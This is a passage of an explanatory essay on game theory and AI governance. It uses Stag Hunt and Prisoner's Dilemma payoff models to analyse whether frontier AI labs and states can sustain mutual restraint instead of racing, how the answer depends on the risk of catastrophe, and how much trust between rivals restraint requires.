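# The repeated Stag Hunt among AI labs: when restraint pays better than racing

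## The Stag Hunt and the choice facing AI labs

The Stag Hunt is a model from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Its two players both do best if they cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone does worst. Either player can avoid that outcome by playing safe. Philosophers and economists use the model for agreements that everyone would like to keep, provided the others do too.

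Some researchers now apply the Stag Hunt to frontier labs, the companies developing AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Such a lab can practise restraint, developing capabilities only as fast as safety work can keep up. Or it can race, developing as fast as possible and accepting the added risk. Many people inside the labs say they want a slower pace, provided that others slow down too. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower progress in September. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a game-theoretic study of the problem, lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk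 among those who soon backed him. Whether the labs can act on these wishes depends a good deal on which game describes their situation.

### Rousseau's hunters

The Stag Hunt comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. A group of men hunting a deer all know that each must stay at his post. But if a hare ran past one of them, Rousseau thought, "he would have gone off in pursuit of it without scruple". In *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2001) added the assumptions that each hunter chooses between deer and hare, that anyone can catch a hare whatever the others do, and that nobody can bring down a deer alone. He found the same structure in David Hume's example of two men rowing a boat, where a man who rows by himself wastes his effort.

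Skyrms used the game as a model of social cooperation, and of the social contract in particular. He argued that life without the contract must be stable, or people could easily leave it, and that life under the contract must be stable too, or it would fall apart. People can therefore be stuck in the worse arrangement even though they all prefer the better one, because anyone who works for the change alone gives something up and gets nothing in return. The game is also called the assurance game or the trust dilemma.

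### Two payoff tables

In game theory, a player is anyone who makes a choice, and a payoff is a number that measures how much a player values an outcome, including its risks. A best reply is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other players do. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's action is a best reply to the others', so no player gains by changing their action alone.

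When two players each choose between restraint and racing, each player has four possible payoffs. A player gets R (reward) if both show restraint, S (sucker) if it shows restraint while the other races, T (temptation) if it races while the other shows restraint, and P (punishment) if both race.

The best-known game of this kind is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which T > R > P > S. With the numbers Skyrms uses (R = 3, S = 1, T = 4, P = 2), and Lab A's payoff first in each cell, it looks like this:

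| Prisoner's Dilemma | Lab B: restraint | Lab B: racing |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A: restraint | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Lab A: racing | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Mutual racing is the only equilibrium, although both labs would prefer mutual restraint, which gives them 3 each. If both are restrained, Lab A can get 4 instead of 3 by switching to racing. If A holds back while B races, A gets 1 and could get 2 by racing too, and the same is true for B when the roles are reversed. If both race, a lab that switches alone drops from 2 to 1.

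For the Stag Hunt, Skyrms values a hare at 3 whatever the other hunter does, a share of the deer at 4 and a lone deer hunt at nothing:

| Stag Hunt | Lab B: restraint | Lab B: racing |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A: restraint | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Lab A: racing | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Mutual restraint is now an equilibrium, because a lab that abandons it drops from 4 to 3. If one lab holds back while the other races, both have reason to switch: the restrained lab would get 3 by racing, and the racing lab would get 4 by holding back. Mutual racing is again an equilibrium, because a lab that stops racing on its own drops from 3 to 0. The game therefore has two stable outcomes. Both labs prefer mutual restraint, but each lab's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

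With these numbers, racing yields a payoff of 3 whatever the other lab does, which is too simple for AI. A lab presumably does better racing against a restrained rival than against one that is also racing. The general definition of the Stag Hunt allows this, since it requires only that R > T, P > S and R > P.

Changing a single payoff can turn a Stag Hunt into a Prisoner's Dilemma. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) fixes R at 3, P at 1 and S at 0 and raises T from 1 to 5. The game is a Stag Hunt until T reaches 3 and a Prisoner's Dilemma beyond that point. Much of the disagreement about AI racing therefore comes down to whether a lab gains by pushing ahead when its rival holds back, which is true only if T is greater than R. In both games P is greater than S, so the usual complaint that a lab which slows down alone will lose ground doesn't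 show which game the labs are in. The employees' reference to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" is an example of this complaint.

Reordering the same payoffs gives three more games. In Deadlock (T > P > R > S), each lab does better by racing whatever the other does, and both prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, so they have nothing to negotiate. In Harmony (R > T and S > P), each lab does better by holding back whatever the other does, so both show restraint without an agreement. In Chicken (T > R > S > P), mutual racing is the worst outcome for both, and each lab wants to do the opposite of what the other does.

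### From hunters to labs

The players differ between papers. Fudenberg and Koh model two profit-maximising firms and think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Katzke and Futerman (2024) treat states as the players and artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) as the prize, and conclude that the race for it is a trust dilemma.

The payoffs depend on who the players are. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms count only the loss of their own future profits when they weigh a disaster. The two economists note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, likewise treat the pure profit motive as a worst case, because a company's other motives rarely push against responsible development. That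 may be too hopeful. A reader of the 2026 essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* pointed out that getting superintelligence soon could determine whether an individual executive dies of old age or lives more or less forever. An executive who believes this has a personal reason to race, separate from profit.

Restraint also has several meanings. For Askell and colleagues, companies cooperate if they maintain an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, which means testing a system's safety, studying its likely effects, and delaying or dropping it if it falls short. Cooperating companies still compete in research. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that a simple split between cooperating and defecting is crude, since investment comes in degrees and a company may neglect safety without deciding to. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses "pause" to mean not building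 superintelligence at all, which is much stricter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes a milder restraint called pacing, in which model training continues but companies have time to make their models safe and outside evaluators have time to confirm it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm picks any speed from zero (pausing) to one (racing), and pacing means advancing at the same rate as safety work.

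Stopping and slowing down are different actions with different values of R, so a result about one does not automatically hold for the other. In the essay, nothing happens if neither side builds, so mutual restraint is worth zero. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms that advance together see their profits grow.

A round is one occasion for choosing between restraint and racing, and events in autumn 2026 suggest several ways to define it. A round could be a training run. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, disclosed that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first large stage of training, by at least six weeks. He called that very substantial in a field where US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead. A round could also be a release or a whole generation of models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic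 CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic has paused model launches and will now wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on its successors. Or a round could be a step up in capability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a proposal by Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, for labs to agree on limits and put safeguards in place before each step.

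A delay is restraint in the game's sense only if the lab would otherwise have gone ahead, and outsiders seldom know whether it would have. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, and says this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The pause followed a series of security incidents, according to *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 (Phoenix Tech). A lab that stops because its own systems have misbehaved may be doing what suits it regardless of its rivals, which would make the game Harmony, if only for a few weeks. Anthropic's delay is the better example of restraint because Amodei says no incident prompted it. Even so, a reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a pretraining run and would have moved its computers to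 later stages of training anyway.

Experimenters can remove such doubts by setting the rules themselves. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game from earlier work in which two companies choose between Safe and Unsafe in every round. Safe moves a company forward by 1, while Unsafe moves it forward by 1.5 and raises its risk of losing everything. The race lasts at least five rounds, with a 0.2 probability of ending after the fifth and after each later round, so it averages nine rounds. The company in front at the end takes a prize.

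Askell and colleagues think AI development could be a perpetual race to stay ahead, with no finish line, in which case labs would choose between restraint and racing many times. If progress became so rapid that one lab could pull decisively ahead, the competition would be more like a single round, and labs would have less reason to cooperate.

### Assurance or enforcement

The same two players can face a Prisoner's Dilemma and a Stag Hunt over the same technology. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* shows this with nuclear weapons. Suppose that building them lowers a country's payoff by 1 but lets it take 2 from an unarmed rival. A country then gets 1 if it alone builds (T), 0 if neither builds (R), −1 if both build (P) and −2 if only its rival builds (S), so each side builds whatever the other does. Once both sides can retaliate, the decision to use the weapons is a Stag Hunt. Peace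 is one equilibrium, because striking a country that has held its fire brings retaliation and a payoff of −2, against 0 for peace. If the other side strikes, striking too gives −4 and holding fire gives −5.

People who think the AI race cannot be stopped usually have something like the building game in mind. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for the research organisation RAND, describes the race this way in its title. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that any arms-control equilibrium around superintelligence would be very unstable because the temptation to break out is so strong. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes him and replies that a racing lab may lose control of its own AI, and that if this is likely and bad enough, a lab whose rival holds back does better to hold back too.

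What would help the labs depends on which game they are in. In the Prisoner's Dilemma table above, suppose Lab A learns for certain that Lab B will hold back. A still gets 4 by racing and only 3 by restraint, so it races. A fine of 1.5 on any lab that races would change that choice. It cuts T to 2.5 and P to 0.5, so restraint gives the higher payoff whatever the other lab does. In the Stag Hunt, knowing that B will hold back is enough, because A then gets 4 by restraint and only 3 by racing. A treaty between such players strictly needs no enforcement, as noted in the essay, but each side needs assurance, meaning good grounds to believe that the other is complying.

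Askell and colleagues therefore rate the Stag Hunt as the easier problem. They list five things that favour cooperation. Four are changes to the payoffs: a higher R, a higher S, a lower T and a lower P. The fifth is confidence that the other side will cooperate, which does not help in a Prisoner's Dilemma until the payoffs have changed. The Stag Hunt is still not easy to solve, however. With the same fine of 1.5 applied to the Stag Hunt table, mutual racing is still an equilibrium, since a lab that held back alone would get 0 instead of 1.5.

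Amodei's 2026 plan includes both remedies. Outside evaluators working inside each lab would provide assurance, and legislation would provide enforcement. Altman and Brockman's proposal from the same year calls for common standards, partly so that cautious companies do not fall behind, but 凤凰网科技 notes that they do not explain how anyone would enforce the standards or mention a role for government. Such an agreement could hold in a Stag Hunt as long as the labs can check on one another, but in a Prisoner's Dilemma every lab that signed it would have a reason to break it.

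The first question is whether mutual restraint is an equilibrium for AI labs, which depends above all on how likely and how severe a catastrophe would be. Even if it is, the labs might not reach it. Racing is the safer choice for a lab that knows nothing about its rival, and Skyrms concedes that rational choice theory does little to explain how players who expect the worst come to expect anything better. Agreement is also harder with more players. Hume thought that two neighbours could easily agree to drain a meadow but that a thousand could not, and there are more than two frontier labs. Restraint, once reached, might not last either, because a lab that keeps its word this year has to decide again at the next training run, when its lead may be smaller and its rivals' work harder to see. But repetition also lets those rivals respond to a breach, and Skyrms shows that this prospect can be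 enough to turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt.

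## When the AI race is a Stag Hunt and when it is a Prisoner's Dilemma

Whether mutual restraint is an equilibrium depends on how a lab weighs the chance to race unopposed for the prize against the risk of losing control of what it builds. The philosopher Vaughn Papenhausen compares the two in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay written for the discussion forum LessWrong and the source of the nuclear example above. Papenhausen models a race to superintelligence between two players, which can be countries or labs.

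### The one-round calculation

Let p be the probability that the winner of the race loses control of its AI. If the winner's AI stays under control, winning is worth W and losing is worth L. Loss of control is a catastrophe worth D to everyone. If nobody builds superintelligence, both labs get 0. A lab that races against a restrained rival is sure to win, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning.

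| What happens | Payoff to Lab A |
|---|---|
| Both hold back | R = 0 |
| A races, B holds back | T = (1 − p)W + pD |
| A holds back, B races | S = (1 − p)L + pD |
| Both race | P = (1 − p)(W + L)/2 + pD |

Restraint is the better reply to restraint when R is greater than T, that is, when 0 > (1 − p)W + pD. Since D is negative, this is the same as p|D| > (1 − p)W, where |D| is the size of the loss. Collecting the terms in p gives

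p > W / (W + |D|).

Racing is the better reply to racing when P is greater than S. P exceeds S by (1 − p)(W − L)/2, which is positive whenever winning beats losing and catastrophe isn't certain. So mutual racing is an equilibrium at any risk below 1. T exceeds P by the same amount, so when R is greater than T, it is also greater than P, and the game meets all three conditions for a Stag Hunt.

If W = 10, L = −10 and D = −90, a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. The game then changes from a Prisoner's Dilemma to a Stag Hunt at p = 10/(10 + 90) = 0.10. At p = 0.12, a lab that races alone gets 0.88 × 10 − 0.12 × 90 = −2, which is worse than the 0 it gets by holding back.

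| | p = 0.05 | p = 0.10 | p = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T | 5 | 0 | −2 |
| P | −4.5 | −9 | −10.8 |
| S | −14 | −18 | −19.6 |
| Game | Prisoner's Dilemma | the switch | Stag Hunt |

The risk of catastrophe at which the race becomes a Stag Hunt depends only on the ratio of |D| to W. If a catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good, a 1% risk is enough, and if the two are the same size, the risk must be 50%. Papenhausen calls a ratio of nine conservative and a ratio of 99 plausible. The essay is partly a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who wrote that deterrence fails for AI unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". In this model, a threshold that high would be right only if losing control of superintelligence were no worse than losing the race to build it.

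Katja Grace's *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) makes the same point without algebra, arguing that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish actor. In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, the game similarly changes from a Prisoner's Dilemma to a coordination game once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first.

Ash's main fear was that a rival would build in secret and succeed, so that "they win and you lose". Making defeat worse leaves the game a Stag Hunt, but the labs need more trust to choose restraint. The payoff from losing, L, appears in neither R nor T, because a lab racing against a restrained rival can't lose the race. If L is −50 instead of −10, then at p = 0.12, T is still −2 and restraint is still the better reply to restraint. But P falls to −28.4 and S to −54.8, so a lab that holds back while its rival races gives up 26.4 instead of 8.8.

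A milder defeat can also change the game, but only when the risk is low. If losing carries no penalty (L = 0) and p is 0.03, mutual racing is worth 2.15 to each lab. Both labs then prefer it to mutual restraint, so the game is Deadlock.

### A catastrophe that strikes everyone

T includes pD because a lab that causes a catastrophe also suffers from it. If the damage fell only on other people, a selfish lab would ignore it and race. But S also includes pD, since holding back does not protect a lab from a rival's mistake, which is one of the better arguments against restraint.

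Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies two players deciding when to deploy AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do all the intellectual work people can). When a catastrophe would harm both players, that harm cancels out of the comparison between deploying and waiting. The same happens in Papenhausen's model. Against a racing rival, a lab at p = 0.12 gets −10.8 by racing and −19.6 by holding back. If the catastrophe is ten times worse, the payoffs become −108 and −116.8, but the gap is still 8.8. Tan calls the conditions under which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region" and shows that it grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

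This is compatible with the Stag Hunt result because Tan assumes that the race is under way and that the opponent will accelerate by default, so the players are already at the bad equilibrium. The two models differ on the effect of a warning shot, a disaster too small to end the race. Tan expects it to deter nobody, because the winner's prize is intact. In the one-round game, a disaster that raised both labs' estimate of p from 0.05 to 0.12 would add a second equilibrium, though labs that were already racing would still need a way to reach it.

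Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs instead. The first is to hold labs liable for deploying unsafe systems, which adds a cost to racing but not to waiting. The second is a windfall clause, which requires the winner to share its prize. In the one-round game, sharing narrows the gap between W and L, and that gap is the only reason P is greater than S.

The cancellation depends on Tan's explicit assumption that the second player's choice does not change that player's probability of ruin. Papenhausen's model assumes this too, since p stays the same when a second lab joins the race. Many people who worry about races think p does change. The central assumption of *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is that racing increases the risks, because it means giving up some safety for speed.

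If that is right, the model needs two probabilities of catastrophe, one for a lab racing alone and one for two labs racing each other. T depends on the first, which may be lower because a lab with no close rival may have time to be careful. Suppose the risk is 5% for a lab racing alone and 12% for two labs racing each other. Then T = 5, R = 0, P = −10.8 and S = −14, which is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Using 12% in the formula for T would have made it look like a Stag Hunt. The usual estimates of catastrophe from AI assume several labs are competing, so they probably overstate the risk from a lab racing alone. The size of the overstatement depends on how much safer a lone developer would be with extra time. If nobody knows how to control superintelligence, the two probabilities may be close.

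A second racer can also add enough danger to turn the game into Harmony, where restraint is better even against a rival that races. If the risk with one racer is 12%, S is −19.6, and P falls below S once the risk with two racers exceeds about 22%.

Much the same happens if the loser's AI can also cause a catastrophe. Papenhausen assumes that the first superintelligence can defeat or prevent any later one, so only the winner's mistakes count. Suppose instead that each of two AIs has an independent 12% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.88², or 22.6%. P is then about −20.3, and restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does. With these payoffs, the game is a Stag Hunt only when each AI's risk is between 10% and 11.1%, and Harmony above that. In the discussion under the essay, Papenhausen agreed that Harmony could cover the upper part of the range,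 with the boundary depending on how dangerous a loser's AI would be. A lab that expects no single system to be able to shut out the rest therefore has more reason to hold back on its own than it would in the basic model.

### The value of restraint and the value of victory

Setting mutual restraint at 0 is partly just a convenient zero point, but it also defines W and D as gains and losses compared with a world in which nobody builds. If restraint is worth R on the same scale, the switch comes at p = (W − R)/(W + |D|). With the numbers above, that is 5% when R = 5 and 15% when R = −5, compared with 10% when R = 0.

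A commentary in Fortune (2026) gives a reason to set R higher. It compares the AI competition between the United States and China to a stag hunt in which the stag includes both the gain from working together and the avoidance of mistakes, such as an escalatory spiral or a reckless use of AI in conflict. This argument for a Stag Hunt holds even if p is small.

There are also reasons to put R lower. The executive of the previous section, who expects superintelligence to save his life, expects to die without it. If a third lab ignores an agreement between two labs and races, the agreement is worth much less than 0 to those two, because both get something like S. And restraint may only postpone the race. If both labs hold back until the risk has fallen to 2% and then race with even odds, restraint is worth −1.8, and the risk at which the game becomes a Stag Hunt rises to 11.8%. At 12% the game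 is still a Stag Hunt, but a lab that keeps to the agreement is only 0.2 better off than one that breaks it.

One reader of the essay pointed out that winning could mean shaping the whole reachable universe by one's own values, which could make W, the size of the prize, at least as large as the loss from catastrophe. The reader doubted that real decision-makers do such utilitarian calculations, but the executive's hope of life extension raises W even without them. Papenhausen replied that most decision-makers in government don't consider life extension, but that the heads of labs very well might.

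The ratio of nine is hard to defend for a company that cares only about profit, because the most it can lose in a catastrophe is everything it has. If winning would double the company's value, W equals |D| and the switch is at 50%. If winning would triple it, the switch is at 67%. Fudenberg and Koh's firms weigh disaster this way. The low switch points in Papenhausen's essay depend on decision-makers who care about other people's deaths, or at least their own, as well as the loss of their shares.

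### Whose estimate of the risk

Labs act on the value of p they believe in. The 2025 post *Why AGI is not like climate change* uses this to argue that AGI is a lasting Prisoner's Dilemma. Overfishing starts as a Prisoner's Dilemma but becomes a Stag Hunt as the fish run out, because everyone can see that the sea is emptying and nobody can profit from an empty one. A lead in AI does not run out, and labs mostly can't see their rivals' failures of control. The promise of absolute power can sustain the race even if it is false, as long as the people deciding whether to build AGI believe it. The post allows one exception: if racers come to expect that they would lose control of what they build, the payoff they expect from racing alone collapses and the game moves toward a Stag Hunt. Changing their expectations would take evidence and persuasion, since nothing in the race itself will shrink the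 prize.

Some lab leaders may already be persuaded of the risk. Papenhausen notes that Amodei and Musk have both put it at 10% or more, that Altman has called it "not zero", and that Hassabis has called it "definitely non-zero" and probably not negligible. Papenhausen concludes that cooperation is possible by the leaders' own estimates, but the quotations don't quite support this. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, 10% is exactly the threshold between a Prisoner's Dilemma and a Stag Hunt. "Not zero" could mean 0.5%, and restraint would then be an equilibrium only for someone who thinks catastrophe is more than 199 times as bad as winning is good.

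*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind a rival. This choice is consistent with both the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. An official choosing between racing and falling behind is comparing P with S, and would also race in the Stag Hunt at p = 0.12. To tell the two games apart, we would need to know whether the official would still race if the rival had verifiably stopped.

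Papenhausen's model also uses the same risk, p, for both sides. Suppose Lab A believes the risk is 12% and Lab B believes it is 5%. B values racing against a restrained rival at 5, so it races whatever A does. A knows this and expects −10.8 from racing and −19.6 from restraint, so it races too. Both labs would have preferred mutual restraint to this outcome, and A's caution made no difference. With several labs, one that is confident enough is enough to start a race. Labs can also differ in how far along they are, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses these differences to distinguish four strategic worlds.

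Labs may also agree that the race is dangerous while each thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. Suppose each lab thinks that its own AI would go wrong 5% of the time and its rival's 20% of the time. The average is 12.5%, above the level at which the game switches to a Stag Hunt. But each lab uses its own 5% to calculate its payoff from racing alone, T = 5, and its rival's 20% to calculate its payoff from holding back while the rival races, S = −26. Mutual racing gives −10.5. Both labs are therefore in a Prisoner's Dilemma, even though each can sincerely say that the race is too dangerous.

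### The case that everyone races

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition can make AI less safe. Each of n teams has a random capability, uniformly distributed between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s, using the winner's own safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the other teams, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

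Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. Against that, the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. The two balance when se/μ = 1/n, so

s = μ/(en),

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose s = 0.5 and five teams choose s = 0.2, so the chance of disaster goes from 50% to 80%. If two teams halve their enmity, they choose full safety. Knowledge makes things worse: two fully hostile teams that know each other's capabilities bring the chance of disaster from a half to two thirds.

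This model can't show whether mutual restraint is an equilibrium, because every team in it builds and there is no payoff for leaving AI unbuilt. In it, a disaster is also never worse than a rival's victory when enmity is at its highest, which is the valuation behind Ash's 50%. The model is still relevant to the risk of racing alone. When capabilities are public, the leading team's safety equals its lead divided by e, up to full safety. A rival that holds back gives the racing lab a long lead, which the lab in this model uses to be safer. That lowers the risk of racing alone and makes the game more like a Prisoner's Dilemma.

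In a more recent model, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI if their number is below a critical cutoff, but above it they race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can also make AGI safer when the number of firms is below the cutoff.

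Dziuda explained why firms race at a loss in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A catastrophe hits a firm whether it is in the market or not, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This is Tan's cancellation again, and in the one-round game it is the inequality P > S with P below zero. It describes how firms behave once others are racing, so it isn't evidence that they would race against a rival that had stopped. In the same result, if one firm can credibly commit to going more slowly, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Full speed is therefore not always a firm's best reply.

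Dasdan (2026) claims in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that restraint is not an equilibrium. Dasdan proves that if each player does better by accelerating, no matter what the others do, and if everyone would still be better off under universal restraint, then universal acceleration is the only equilibrium. With two identical players, this game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The proof is sound, and Dasdan has had it checked by computer, but it applies to AI development only if both conditions hold there.

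For the first condition, Dasdan argues that a lab can gain a decisive lead by accelerating while its competitors hold back, and that it must accelerate when they do or become obsolete. For the second, Dasdan argues that loss of control would hurt the winner as much as anyone, and that no lab knows in advance that it will win. These two arguments are in tension. Dasdan suggests that hasty development could make the expected value of winning negative. If that also held for a lab racing against restrained rivals, T would be below 0, racing would no longer be the better reply to restraint, and the first condition would fail. Dasdan therefore needs a risk large enough to make a race bad for everyone but small enough that a lab still gains by racing alone. In the running example, both conditions hold when p is above zero and below 10%.

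Dasdan concedes much of this, writing that the paper argues for the conditions informally but does not establish them, and that the problem is one of assurance if no actor gains by departing alone. But the paper also supports the pessimists by showing that, when the players differ, universal acceleration can be the only equilibrium even if only one of them always prefers to accelerate. The two labs that put the risk at 12% and 5% are an example of this.

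### The case from national security

Many advocates of racing say that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, so the United States has to build it before China does. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the premise that superintelligence would give this advantage and argues that it makes racing self-defeating.

If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear-armed state, that state would have reason to attack the project before it was finished, perhaps by striking data centres or chip factories. Gaining such an advantage would also require AI to improve extremely fast, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and the danger of losing control is thought to be greatest when improvement is fast. And if a state did win, whoever controlled its AI would have enough power to end its democracy.

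So W and p can't vary independently in the one-round game. Someone who assigns the prize a higher value because the technology is so powerful has to assign a higher risk as well. The danger of war also lowers T, even if the builders are good at control. If a 6% chance of an equally bad war is added to a 5% chance of losing control, T drops from 5 to −1, and the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes a Stag Hunt.

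Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, so their argument shows the direction in which this risk shifts the payoffs, but not whether the shift is large enough to turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. The argument also assumes that states care most about survival. A government that wanted world domination as an end in itself would put a higher value on winning.

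The argument is weaker for competing companies than for states. One lab does not have to fear a military strike from another. The risk of concentrated power may not deter labs from racing either, because the head of a lab could see that power as part of the prize, even if it would be a disaster for a democracy. Of the three dangers, only loss of control threatens a company in the same way as a state, so the case for a Stag Hunt between labs rests mostly on it.

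*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, November 2026) calls mutual restraint on frontier AI the rational choice for both the United States and China. In a Stag Hunt, that is true if both hold back together. But at p = 0.12, a government that held back while the other raced would get −19.6, the worst payoff in the table, so holding back is rational for either government only if it has good enough reason to expect the other to do the same.

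## How much trust restraint requires

Two labs can both prefer mutual restraint, know that they both prefer it, and still end up racing. Each has to choose before it knows what the other has chosen, and wrongly trusting a rival is worse than wrongly distrusting it. At a 12% risk of catastrophe, a lab in the running example loses 8.8 from the first mistake and only 2 from the second. Economists call doubt about what the other player will do strategic uncertainty, and it remains even when both players know every payoff.

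### The trust threshold

Suppose a lab thinks its rival will hold back with probability q. Its expected payoff is qR + (1 − q)S from restraint and qT + (1 − q)P from racing. Restraint pays at least as well when

q(R − T) ≥ (1 − q)(P − S).

Here R − T is the cost of distrusting a rival that holds back, and P − S is the cost of trusting a rival that races. The lowest q that satisfies the inequality is the trust threshold:

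q* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

With W = 10, L = −10 and D = −90, a lab that puts the risk at 12% does better by holding back only if it is more than 8.8/10.8, or about 81%, sure that its rival will hold back too. If it puts the risk at 20%, it need only be about 44% sure.

| Risk of catastrophe (p) | R − T | P − S | Trust threshold (q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 9 | 100% |
| 12% | 2 | 8.8 | 81% |
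| 15% | 5 | 8.5 | 63% |
| 18% | 8 | 8.2 | 51% |
| 20% | 10 | 8 | 44% |
| 30% | 20 | 7 | 26% |

Most of the fall comes from R − T. Racing alone quickly becomes less attractive as the risk rises, but what a lab loses by being left behind hardly changes.

The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten gave names to the two considerations that pull against each other here. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. In a Stag Hunt that is always mutual restraint. An action is risk-dominant, in a symmetric game between two players, if it pays better against a rival who is equally likely to do either thing. Restraint is risk-dominant when q* is below one half, which is the same as R − T > P − S. With L = −W, this works out as

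p > 2W / (2W + |D|),

or 20/110, about 18%. Between 10% and 18% the race is therefore a Stag Hunt in which racing is the safer bet.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* calls an agreement feasible, in the game-theoretic sense, once the risk of catastrophe reaches 10%. That is correct, but at 10% a lab would have to be certain that its rival will hold back. A lab with no idea what its rival will do should race until the risk reaches 18%. If catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good, the two thresholds are 1% and just under 2%.

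Hunter Ash's fear of losing the race also affects how much trust restraint requires more than it affected which kind of game the labs are playing. If L is −50 instead of −10, a lab at p = 0.12 must be 93% sure that its rival will show restraint, and restraint becomes risk-dominant only at a risk of 31%. If losing did no harm (L = 0), the lab would need to be only 69% sure. In the case where restraint only postpones the race, a lab gained just 0.2 by keeping to the agreement, so it would need to be 98% sure.

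### More than two labs

Suppose a single racer can spoil restraint for everyone. A lab at p = 0.12 then needs 81% confidence that all its rivals will hold back. If the rivals decide independently and the lab trusts them equally, it must be about 90% sure of each of two rivals, because 0.9 × 0.9 is 0.81, or about 95% sure of each of four. At p = 0.20, it needs 67% confidence that all will hold back, or about 82% in each of two rivals. Adding labs makes restraint harder even if each lab is just as trustworthy.

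The 95% figure rests on two simplifications. First, it gives a race among several labs the same payoffs as a race between two, although a lab that joins a crowded race is less likely to win. Correcting for this lowers the figure only to 94.9%, because with rivals that reliable there is seldom more than one racer. Second, it assumes that the rivals decide independently, which matters much more. If all four answer to the same regulator, or react in the same way to the same evidence, they will tend to hold back together or race together. In the extreme case, they all make the same choice, so being 81% sure of one means being 81% sure of all four.

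Some kinds of restraint can work without every lab taking part. If most labs adopted a safety standard, for example, a government might impose it on the rest. In 2009 Jorge Pacheco, Francisco Santos, Max Souza and Brian Skyrms studied Stag Hunts of this type, in which the hunt succeeds if a minimum number of the group takes part. With five labs and the same payoffs for success and failure as before, each lab has to be 95% sure that each rival will hold back if all five are needed. The figure falls to 80% if four are enough, and to about 60% if three are enough.

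However, a quorum can leave room for free riders. In the game that Pacheco and colleagues studied, everyone shares the benefit, including players who contribute nothing. Once enough players contribute, another may give up more by joining than it gains, so the group can settle into a mix of contributors and free riders. That might be tolerable for a safety standard, but a quorum doesn't prevent loss of control if a single lab outside it can cause the catastrophe by itself.

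### When each lab makes its own estimate

In 1993 the economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed that risk dominance can decide the outcome even when the players know almost everything. They studied what are now called global games, in which each player sees the payoffs with a small private error.

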